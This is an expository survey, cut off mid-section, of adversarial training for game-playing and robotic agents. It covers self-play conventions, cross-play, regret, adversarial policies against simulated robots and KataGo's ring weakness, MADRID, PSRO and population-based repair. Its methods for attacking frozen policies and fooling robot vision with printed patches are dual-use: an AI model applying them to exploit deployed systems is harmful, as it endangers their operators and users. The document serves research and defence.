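# Adversarial training for robust and diverse policies: finding flaws, repairing them and building varied populations

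## Policies, partners and the scores that compare them

In research on interacting AI agents, adversarial training is a family of methods in which one agent learns to make another agent score badly. An agent is a program that observes a situation (a board, a kitchen, a hand of cards) and picks actions in it. Designers use the first agent's attacks to find the second agent's weaknesses, and can then train the second agent against the same attacks. The methods first succeeded in competitive games, where every player already faces an opponent. They are harder to apply to games in which the players share one score, and most of the disagreement in the field comes from attempts to do so.

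An agent's *policy*, written π, gives the probability of each action based on what the agent has observed. When two policies play a game, their *expected return*, U(π₁, π₂), is the sum of the rewards, averaged over the chance in the game and in the policies. Later rewards usually count slightly less. If the two players collect different rewards, their expected returns are written U₁ and U₂. The return depends on both policies, so π₁ can only be scored with or against another policy.

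In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions, observes what follows and receives rewards. Over many games, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy to increase the expected sum of those rewards.

A *best response* to π₂ is any policy that scores as high as possible when π₂ sits in the other seat:

BR(π₂) = arg max over π₁ of U₁(π₁, π₂)

An agent that trains long enough with one fixed partner approaches a best response to that partner, but it could do well or badly with any other.

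### Opponents and teammates

Take two players who each choose Left or Right at the same moment, without talking. Each cell below gives the row player's reward first and the column player's second. In a *zero-sum game* one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Here the row player wins by matching and the column player by differing:

| Zero-sum | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
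| **Row: Left** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Row: Right** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

In a *cooperative game* all players receive the same reward. Here both want to match:

| Cooperative | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

*Self-play* is play between copies of one policy, or between partners that trained together. Suppose the row player chooses Left 60% of the time early in training. In the zero-sum game, the column player's best response is to choose Right every time, which earns it an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. Training therefore pushes the row player to choose Left less often. This pressure disappears only when the row player chooses Left and Right equally often, because the column player can exploit any other mix. Simple learners may circle the even mix instead of settling on it.

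The same 60% lean leads to the opposite result in the cooperative game. The column player's best response is to choose Left every time, and the row player's best response is then to do the same. Both score 1 per round, and neither can gain by changing. The row player's policy is still flawed, since it would score 0 with a partner who picks Right, but it never meets such a partner in training. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason cooperative self-play produces brittle agents: an agent that probes its partner's weakness lowers its own reward, so learning avoids the weakness and leaves it unrepaired.

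If the first lean had been towards Right, the pair would have ended up at Right. A *convention* is one of several workable ways of coordinating, and it succeeds only if the partners share it. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used a ten-lever version of the game, in which two players score a point if they pull the same lever. Strangers choosing at random can expect 0.1. The researchers then lowered the payoff of one lever to 0.9. That lever is the sensible choice for two strangers because it is the only one that stands out. Self-play agents never picked it, and they earned the full 1.0 with their training partners but failed entirely with agents from other training runs.

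An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no player gains by departing alone. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable, so each player can take its policy from a different equilibrium and neither loses by it. Finding any equilibrium therefore guarantees a player a minimum score, even against the worst-case opponent. The equilibria in the cooperative table are not interchangeable. Left–Left and Right–Right are both equilibria, but if one player chooses Left and the other chooses Right, they score 0.

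An agent that has only encountered good play also copes much better with a bad opponent than with a bad teammate. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the AI expects a reward of 3 against a sensible opponent, but gets 7 when the human blunders. In the cooperative tree, the AI heads for a shared reward of 8, but the human takes the wrong branch and they get 1, the worst outcome on the tree.

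### Hanabi and Overcooked

Much of the evidence on cooperative agents comes from two games. One is Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, who each see everyone's cards except their own. The group tries to build five stacks, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. On a turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of eight shared tokens on a hint, which points out all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand. Discarding earns a token back. Three wrong plays end the game.

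Bard and colleagues calculate that a group can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to tell everyone the colour and rank of every card they need. Good players therefore give hints extra meaning. If a player's partner says that one particular card is red when another hint was possible, the player may infer that the partner wants that card played. This works only if both players interpret the hint the same way. *ConventionPlay* (2026) compares conventions to languages. Each convention corresponds to a set of policies, and an adaptive policy can belong to several sets, as a bilingual person belongs to two groups of speakers.

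Reinforcement learning produces many such languages. Bard and colleagues trained agents separately, and one learned to use colour hints to signal that its teammate's fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to signal which card to play. The researchers then paired ten of these agents, plus one from a different algorithm, in every combination. The agents scored 20 or more when paired with themselves but far less with each other, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent. The scoring rule makes the drop larger, because a team that loses its third life gets zero no matter how many cards it has placed.

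Overcooked is a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version for research, in which players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it, which earns the team 20 points. Each cook can move in four directions, stand still, or interact with what is in front of it. The five original layouts pose different problems. One is so cramped that the cooks keep colliding, and another separates them so that neither can finish a soup alone.

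For each layout, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people and trained two imitation models on separate halves of the data. One model served as a practice partner, and the other was held in reserve as a stand-in for a real person. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that merely imitated people. Human clumsiness explains only part of the drop, since an agent that had practised with the stand-in scored much higher alongside it. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly.

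### Reading a cross-play table

*Cross-play* is play between policies that did not train together. Suppose two teams, A and B, have each learned a two-player cooperative game through self-play:

| | Second seat: A | Second seat: B |
|---|---|---|
| **First seat: A** | 10 | 1 |
| **First seat: B** | 1 | 10 |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores. The other two cells hold the mixed pairs, one for each way of seating them, and the cross-play score of A and B is the average of the two:

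XP(A, B) = ½ [U(A₁, B₂) + U(B₁, A₂)]

The gap between the average on the diagonal and the average off it is 10 − 1 = 9. Researchers usually take a large gap as a sign that the teams rely on arbitrary conventions, as Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) do in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*. Hu and colleagues proposed the test as a cheap substitute for trials with people, reasoning that agents that cannot play with others trained by the same method are unlikely to manage with a human. Their standard Hanabi agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. In one bad pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second".

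The cross-play score of 1 in the table has at least two possible explanations. A and B may both play to score well but follow incompatible conventions, so that each misreads the other. Or one of them may sabotage the game when its partner behaves like a stranger, for example by blocking access to the dishes. Both explanations fit all four scores. Sabotage is implausible after ordinary self-play, which never rewards a low score. But some training methods reward low cross-play scores to encourage different strategies, and sabotage is one way to produce those scores.

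A third possible explanation is that the agents face situations they never met in training. *OvercookedV2* (2025) traces most of the gap in the original Overcooked kitchens to this cause. Training that covered more of those situations gave much better cross-play, with an average of 140 points in the layout that separates the cooks. On this account, most of the layouts have a straightforward solution and few rival conventions. Low scores in Overcooked, including those of the self-play agents paired with the human stand-in, may therefore reflect unfamiliar situations more than conflicting conventions.

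Hanabi allows a more direct check for conventions. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, object that a drop in score shows that a convention existed but not what it was or where the players used it. *OvercookedV2* suggests that a drop may not show even that a convention existed. For every card played, they compute the exact probability that it fails given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and compare this with how often plays really fail. People on an online Hanabi site failed 26 percentage points less often than the literal reading predicts. The margin was less than 2 points for agents trained to take hints only literally, and about 22 for agents trained to read more into them. These margins are better evidence of conventions than a drop in score, though the researchers concede that a partner who simply tends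 to hint at playable cards would also produce some of the effect. The site's players also teach one another a published system.

Self-play does not always produce private codes. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), driving agents from five separate training runs performed about as well with each other as with themselves. Models can also adopt incompatible conventions without self-play. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob must guess which. Alice can either switch a light on or off without penalty or give up 5 points to let Bob see the animal. A right guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10, so showing Bob the animal guarantees a net 5, while the light works only if both players agree on what it means. Gemini 3 Pro settled on "on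 means cat" and GPT-5.2 on "on means dog", and each defended its choice as the natural one. Two much smaller models chose the safe 5 points. Results for newer models were mixed. More reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### Regret

A score of 1 is only a failure if somebody could have done better. *Cooperative regret* builds that comparison in. For a teammate τ and an *ego agent*, the agent in training to work with partners it has not met, it is

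regret = (max over π of U(π, τ)) − U(ego, τ)

Suppose the ego agent belongs to team A and its teammate to team B. The best partner for that teammate scores 10 and the ego agent scores 1, so the regret is 9. If the teammate is instead a cook who blocks the serving counter all game with every partner, the ego agent scores 0, but so would anyone else, and the regret is 0. A search for the lowest score therefore picks the blocker, while a search for the highest regret picks the member of team B, with whom the ego agent can learn to do better. A search for the highest regret can still pick a saboteur, though. If a teammate helps its own partner score 10 and blocks all others, the ego agent scores 0 and the regret is 10.

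### What an adversary is for

Lauffer and colleagues sort the uses of adversaries into three. An adversary can find flaws: the *victim*, the policy under attack, stays fixed while the adversary learns to lower its score. It can help repair them, if the victim goes on learning during the attack. And a whole set of agents can train for high scores within each team and low scores between teams, which is meant to produce varied strategies. For the first two uses the adversary's objective is the same:

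minimise U_victim(π_victim, π_adversary) over π_adversary

In a zero-sum game, the victim's reward is the negative of the adversary's, so an adversary that minimizes it is an ordinary opponent playing to win. In a cooperative game, the two share the same reward, so the adversary's objective is to ruin its own score. It can usually do this by sabotaging the task, whatever the victim does.

Nearly all researchers who use adversaries in cooperative games restrict them, but they disagree about what an adversarial partner should be allowed to do. Lauffer and colleagues would allow any behaviour that is a best response to at least one possible partner. Others require that someone be able to reach a decent score with the adversary, or that it behave as a person plausibly might. Each restriction excludes some partners that only sabotage the game, but also risks excluding a difficult partner that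 the agent will later have to work with.

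## Opponents trained to find flaws in competitive games

The case for leaving an adversary unrestricted is strongest in zero-sum games, where hurting the victim and winning are the same goal:

min over π_adversary of U_victim(π_victim, π_adversary) = − max over π_adversary of U_adversary(π_victim, π_adversary)

In a zero-sum game, the policy that maximizes the adversary's score also minimizes the victim's, which makes it a best response to the victim. The rules already determine which ways of stopping an opponent are allowed, so sabotage needs no separate treatment. For example, a goalkeeper who blocks every shot is playing well. Restricting the adversary cannot lower the victim's score further, and it may exclude the one opponent that would have exposed the flaw.

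Two-player zero-sum games also have a fixed value against which to measure a policy, the average score that a player can guarantee with best play. A policy's *exploitability* is how far below that value a best response can push its average score. The zero-sum matching game has a value of 0, so the row player who chose Left 60% of the time has an exploitability of 0.2. In a large game nobody can compute the best response, but any trained adversary gives a lower bound on exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well.

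That bound can be loose, because the equality describes the best possible adversary and training may produce a much weaker one. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against an attacker, cites earlier findings that an attacker with a purely zero-sum reward may stop improving and stay weak. To address this, it rewards the attacker separately for causing safety failures.

### Attacking a frozen policy

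Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced the standard form of the attack. They kept to zero-sum games on purpose, because in a partly cooperative activity such as driving even the best policy may be exploitable. Their method has four steps:

1. **Freeze the victim.** Its policy stops learning. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic, since developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then leave it unchanged.
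2. **Treat the victim as part of the environment.** Let T(s, a, b) give the chances of each next situation when the adversary takes action a and the victim takes action b in situation s. With the victim fixed, the adversary faces a one-player problem with T_adversary(s, a) = T(s, a, b), where b is a random draw from π_victim in that situation. The victim now responds to the adversary's actions in a regular way, as a ball or a slippery floor would.
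3. **Train the adversary by reinforcement learning.** It gets a positive reward at the end of a game it wins and a negative one otherwise. It can play the victim as often as it likes, but has no access to the victim's network.
4. **Watch how it wins.** A high win rate alone could mean that the adversary has simply become the stronger player.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) look for a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats a third player, and that player beats the adversary. A specific weakness in the victim can explain such a result more easily than general skill can.

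### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against policies that another team had trained by self-play to control simulated robots. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Another game is a penalty shootout. In a third, two robots wrestle on a round platform, and a robot wins if it is still standing after the other has fallen. The original policies had trained for 680 to 1,360 million timesteps, while each adversary trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

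In the running game, an ordinary self-play blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without the two robots touching.

To find out why, the researchers "masked" the runner by replacing the blocker's real position in its observations with a constant value typical of the start of a game. If the adversary had been winning by getting in the way, masking should have made the runner's task harder. It did against the ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. But against the adversary, the masked runner won 99% of its games. The adversary had therefore been winning through the effect of its pose on the runner's observations.

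Gleave and colleagues tested whether any strange opponent would confuse a policy that has only met normal ones. They used one robot that moved at random and another that did not move. Both won less than 1% of games in running and wrestling, so strangeness was not enough there. But in the shootout they won between 30% and 50%, which suggests that unfamiliarity accounts for a good part of the weakness in that game.

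The attack worked better against some victims and bodies than others. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the platform. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies, called ants, instead of humanoid ones. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of the numbers the victim observes. The humanoid's joints account for 24 of these numbers and the ant's for 15. But a four-legged robot is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of those numbers.

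### KataGo

These robots were not especially good at their games, so a much stronger policy, trained for much longer, might not have such flaws. Wang and colleagues tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and compete to control the larger area. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones, removing it from the board, by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with 4,096 visits, it plays far better than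 any human.

The adversary also used a network and a tree search, with 600 visits a move. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's replies from what it would play itself, but the adversary's search predicted them with KataGo's own network. The attacker must therefore be able to run that network on any position, which is more access than Gleave and colleagues assumed, though it has no access to the network's weights. The adversary started from random weights and trained against a series of opponents, first early versions of KataGo and later stronger versions with more search. It learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have trained it to play like KataGo.

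The adversary first learned to get KataGo to pass when passing ended the game with the adversary ahead, under the computer scoring rules that KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass too early, and the adversary using this trick lost every game. They ran the attack again on the patched program.

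The second adversary wins by capturing a ring of stones. It first places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join into a ring. The adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside and then captures it, usually taking enough stones to decide the game. In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that they thought a person with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The ring itself seems to cause the mistake. When the researchers changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring, the true state of the game hardly changed, but many versions of KataGo evaluated it completely differently.

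| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (patched version) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

More search helps, but it is slow. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, each taken from the last point where it could still have won. It chose a losing move in all five.

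The adversary is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games against the public on an online server, it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. Amateurs can therefore beat a program that beats KataGo, even though KataGo beats professionals. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo, which is much less but still a large amount.

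Other Go programs share the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman programs. Those rates are low, but its search was still predicting KataGo's moves, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People applied the attack to other programs more successfully than the adversary did. A Go expert on the team studied the game records and then, with no computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not built. He also won after giving it nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the other programs that lose to ring attacks. KataGo's developer has since added ring positions to its training,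 but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries that beat the updated versions too.

### Many flaws instead of one

An adversary that already wins by exploiting one flaw gains nothing from finding a second. Wang and colleagues found the ring attack only because they had blocked the passing trick and started again. The passing adversary also became more specialized as it trained. It kept beating the latest KataGo, but its win rate against an earlier version fell to about 22%.

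A search can instead collect different kinds of flaws from the start. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, built such a search, MADRID, and used it on TiZero, a program that had learned simulated eleven-a-side football over 45 days of training. MADRID looks for starting positions from which TiZero plays worse than some other policy would, and does not train an opponent.

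The researchers divided the pitch into 160 zones according to where the ball starts. They also collected 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and the game's three built-in bots. Each combination of a zone and a reference policy has its own slot in an archive, and each slot holds one position. After filling some slots at random, the search repeats a simple loop:

1. Take a stored position and shift the players and the ball slightly at random.
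2. Let the reference policy play from there against TiZero, and let TiZero play from there against itself. Repeat this four times.
3. Compute the estimated regret.
4. Store the new position in the slot for its zone if the slot is empty or holds a position with lower regret.

The estimate compares the reference policy with TiZero in the same seat, against the same opponent:

estimated regret = V(reference, TiZero) − V(TiZero, TiZero)

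Here V is the average outcome, counting 1 for a goal by the first side, −1 for a goal by the second and 0 for no goal. If a simple bot scores from a position where TiZero, playing itself, does not, the regret is 1 and the bot has shown a better way to play. True regret would compare TiZero with the best possible policy, so a reference policy can only give a lower bound. Weak reference policies are therefore usable, since an easy bot that loses nearly every match may still shoot at the right time.

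The archive prevents the search from focusing only on one weakness. A position near TiZero's goal that is terrible for TiZero cannot replace a milder one near the halfway line, because they occupy different slots. By the end, the reference policies scored against TiZero within 128 timesteps in about 70% of the stored positions. A game normally lasts 3,000 timesteps. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and described 11 kinds of mistake. TiZero passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own net. Its players sprinted all the time, so an attacker who walked with the ball could get past three of them.

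These figures probably overstate the weakness somewhat. Each slot keeps the highest regret recorded for it, and an average over four short games can be high by luck. The search can also place 20 players anywhere on the pitch, including in arrangements that a real match might never reach. The 11 kinds are stronger evidence than the averages, since each comes with a recording of TiZero failing and another policy succeeding from the same start.

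### What a win proves

A single win against a program may not show that the program has a flaw. In Fog of War chess, players see only the squares their own pieces can reach. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) presents Obscuro, a superhuman program for this game, which with small probability loses in two moves to a sequence that any beginner could play. This need not be a flaw, because good play with hidden information involves some gambles that occasionally fail. To show a flaw, an opponent must hold the program's average result over many games below what best play would guarantee. The attacks on the runner and on KataGo easily meet this standard. In Go, an expert can also give direct evidence of a flaw by identifying the move that lost the game, because nothing is hidden.

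A successful attack proves that the flaw exists and gives a minimum for how much damage it can do, but does not show how often the flaw matters when nobody is looking for it. KataGo's flaw seems to hardly ever matter in those conditions. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the rings, which rarely form in normal games. The MADRID results for TiZero are similar. On positions drawn at random, the average regret was slightly below zero, meaning that TiZero did slightly better on average than the reference policies.

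A KataGo user can ignore the rings if opponents play as they always have, but a flaw's rarity in past games does not protect against an opponent who has read about it. Human players were soon beating top programs with ring attacks.

### Attacks since 2025

Training an opponent against a frozen policy has become a routine way to measure how easily the policy can be exploited. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applies this test to Solly, a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training a fresh opponent against each of several saved versions. The opponent earned about 1.0 units a round against a version with only 10,000 steps of training, but only about 0.25 against much later versions. Self-play was therefore removing weaknesses that this kind of opponent could find, though a stronger one might find more. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same test to compare training methods. A policy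 that had practised alone was easier to exploit than almost all of those that had trained in the two-player game.

Some attacks are designed to work with less information or in settings with more agents. In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker has no access to the victim's network. A language model helps design the adversary's rewards, and the attack concentrates on moments when a poor action by the victim would do the most damage. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the attacking role to a third party that is neither teammate nor opponent. It also objects to using the victim's loss as the whole reward, because an untrained adversary facing a cooperating team gets almost nothing but negative rewards and may never learn.

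An adversary can also have a goal other than winning. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models trained to continue sequences of moves. One of its adversaries always plays the legal move most likely to make the model reply with an illegal one. An illegal reply is enough to show that the model has failed to track the rules or the board.

Several recent attacks give the attacker powers that no opponent in the game would have. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), the attacker deletes some of a poker agent's legal actions before the agent chooses. The agent's winnings correlated strongly (0.81) with how much real choice it had left. This matters if somebody might tamper with the system, but it does not show that the agent plays ordinary poker badly.

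Attacks on robots have moved towards altering what the robot sees. *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) places printed patterns on objects that a robot arm has to handle. The researchers optimised the patterns against one policy and tried them on four others. One of the four succeeded at 99% of its tasks without a pattern and at 37% to 42% with one. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) did something similar outside simulation, using a specially designed object to misdirect a robot as it reached for a soup can. The masked runner had already shown that an opponent can win through the victim's observations alone. But a patterned object has no score to maximise, so researchers can't use the zero-sum argument to decide which patterns are fair. They have to judge what somebody could plausibly put in front of the robot.

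## Training against many opponents to repair flaws

The obvious way to repair a flaw is to train the victim against the adversary that found it. This leads to a loop in which an adversary learns to beat a fixed victim, the victim learns to beat that adversary, and the attack starts again.

Gleave and colleagues tried one round of retraining on their simulated robots, training a victim against the adversary that had beaten it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) report in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the retrained victim held up against that adversary, but that repeating the attack to train a new one succeeded. The victim had also become worse against ordinary opponents.

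Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, use the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary controls the wind to explain the problem. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north to cancel it, and may topple when the wind stops. An adversary that switches to a south wind will beat it easily. If the robot then trains only against the south wind, it may forget how to handle the north wind.

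### Rock-paper-scissors

The same thing happens in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Suppose the victim starts by always playing Rock, and each side in turn learns a best response to the other:

| Round | Adversary learns | Victim then learns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Scissors |
| 2 | Rock | Paper |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock |

Every round of training succeeds, but after three rounds the victim is back where it started. It beats Paper after round 1 but loses to it again after round 3. Its exploitability is 1 throughout, which is the worst possible value.

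An old remedy, called *fictitious play*, is to keep every past policy and train each new one against an opponent drawn at random from all of them. Both players have the same moves here, so one shared pool is enough. Suppose it starts with a single Rock. Paper is the best response and joins the pool. Against one Rock and one Paper, another Paper wins half its games and draws the rest, averaging 1/2, while Scissors averages 0 and Rock −1/2. So a second Paper joins, and so on:

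| Pool (Rock, Paper, Scissors) | Best response | Its average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Paper | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Paper | 1/2 |
| 1, 2, 0 | Paper or Scissors (add Scissors) | 1/3 |
| 1, 2, 1 | Scissors | 1/4 |
| 1, 2, 2 | Scissors | 1/5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Scissors or Rock (add Rock) | 1/6 |
| 2, 2, 3 | Rock | 1/7 |

The newest policy still moves from Paper to Scissors to Rock, but the pool approaches an even mix. A player who draws a policy at random from the last pool loses at most 1/7 per round on average, but a player who used only the newest policy would be as exploitable as before.

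### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives the same weight to every past opponent, including the feeble early ones. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a more general method, *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), which lets the designer choose the weights. An oracle here is any procedure that finds an approximate best response. For two players, PSRO works like this:

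1. **Start small.** Give each player a pool containing one policy, which acts at random.
2. **Fill in a payoff table.** Play each policy in one pool against each policy in the other and record the average scores.
3. **Compute a mixture.** Treat the table as a small game in which a move consists of picking a policy, and use it to give each policy a probability.
4. **Train a new best response.** For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture. The opponents stay frozen while it learns.
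5. **Repeat.** Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2, where only the new cells need filling in.

The rule used in step 3 determines how the method behaves. If the newest policy gets all the weight, the players cycle as before. Equal weights give fictitious play. Weights taken from an equilibrium of the payoff table give an older algorithm called double oracle.

In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium option needs only three policies. The pool starts with Rock and adds Paper. With only those two moves, the equilibrium is to play Paper every time, so the next best response is Scissors. With all three moves in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time, and no opponent can average more than 0 against it. This is much faster than fictitious play, but it still needs every move in the game. Lanctot and colleagues note that in the worst case the method must list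 every strategy, which is impossible in a large game.

*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) explains that in two-player zero-sum games, the equilibrium of the payoff table approaches that of the full game as the pools of policies grow, provided that training keeps finding new ones. Reinforcement learning may fail to find them. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes that the guarantees do not extend beyond two-player zero-sum games.

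Lanctot and colleagues also saw a risk that a new policy trained only against equilibrium opponents would get no practice in situations those opponents never reach. They therefore gave every policy in the pool at least a small probability of being chosen as an opponent.

One test of PSRO used a faster, parallel version on laser tag, a game in which two agents on a small map score by hitting each other with light beams. On three maps, agents that had simply learned side by side lost 34%, 63% and 72% of their combined score when paired with agents from other training runs. Agents trained with the PSRO variant lost 5.5%, 8% and 15% when they played the whole mixture of policies. Playing only the newest policy gave larger losses on two of the maps but a slightly smaller one on the third. The results show that training against a mixture helps with unfamiliar opponents, but none of these opponents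 had trained to attack the agent.

A second test, on a six-card version of poker, did measure exploitability. PSRO improved faster at first than a method based on fictitious play, but levelled off at a higher exploitability. PSRO won more than the other method against weak fixed opponents, perhaps because its policies had learned to recognise and exploit their mistakes.

PSRO is an old method, and the survey *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024) covers its many variants. The computation it requires is still a problem, because each new policy needs a round of training and more games to fill in the table. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) identifies those games as the main computational burden. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to reduce the play needed for training.

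### The AlphaStar league

The best-known use of a population is AlphaStar (2019), a program by Vinyals and colleagues for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Its agents trained in a *league*, a large population whose members play one another. Main agents learn to win against the league as a whole, while *exploiters*, as Vinitsky and colleagues describe them, train specifically against the main agents to stop them from developing exploitable strategies. An exploiter can therefore be useful even if, like the Go adversary, it would lose to most other players.

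AlphaStar reached Grandmaster level, the top tier of the game's public rankings, which was a major result in 2019. But a high rank shows only that the program beats people who are playing normally, and KataGo did that too.

### Do more adversaries help?

AlphaStar and PSRO both change several things at once, so it is hard to tell from them how the number of opponents affects the results. Vinitsky and colleagues varied that number in experiments with three simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a four-legged ant. The adversary added its own push to each of the robot's movements, up to a quarter of the robot's maximum. At the start of each episode, one adversary was picked at random from the population. The total amount of practice stayed the same, so more adversaries meant less practice for each.

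The researchers then tested the robots without an adversary, on eight surfaces-and-bodies combinations per robot that had unfamiliar friction. The average rewards were:

| Adversaries in training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| 1 | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| 3 | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| 5 | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Training against three adversaries instead of one helped the hopper a lot, the half-cheetah somewhat, and the ant hardly at all. The researchers tried up to eleven adversaries on the hopper and got the best results with three. They suspect that larger populations left each adversary undertrained, but did not test this.

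Vinitsky and colleagues also swapped adversaries between training runs. A hopper that had trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against adversaries from other runs, while a hopper that had trained with three was generally unaffected by the swap. They acknowledge that weaker adversaries could produce the same pattern, though the better scores on unfamiliar surfaces make that explanation less likely.

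A swapped adversary has still never trained against the robot it faces. Czempin and Gleave used a harder test, training a new attacker against the finished victim. In their method, the victim and a population of opponents take turns learning. Every opponent gets as much training as the victim, so the total training with n opponents is n + 1 times that of training the victim alone.

In a zero-sum version of laser tag, attackers needed on average fewer than 15 million timesteps to outperform victims that had trained by self-play for 25 million. The average attacker against these victims got worse after about 20 million timesteps, which may have more to do with unstable training than with the victims' strength. When victims trained against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents instead, the time attackers needed generally rose with population size, and almost doubled with 80. But each additional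 opponent helped less, and attackers that kept training eventually beat these victims too, on average.

The results were different in the other game, Simple Push, where one agent knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out from the first agent's movements. The researchers could not find a successful attack until they added a channel through which the agents could send meaningless messages. Training against two opponents then made the victim much more robust, and populations of 4, 8 and 16 brought no noticeable further improvement. Attackers needed at least as much training as the victim to outperform it, and even with twice as much they gained little.

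Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many distinct strategies a game allows. Simple Push has only a few, while laser tag has many. If they are right, a small population can cover the strategies in a simple game, but even a large one may never cover them in a game that allows many.

### Three defences in Go

Go is a favourable test of whether flaws can be repaired in a complex game, because the rules limit what the attacker can do and people can quickly teach a novice to stop the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences.

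In December 2022, KataGo's developer began having it practice from positions containing rings. These positions started 0.08% of its training games at first, and later a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo no longer lost to the original ring adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary's successor further, and it won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions a move.

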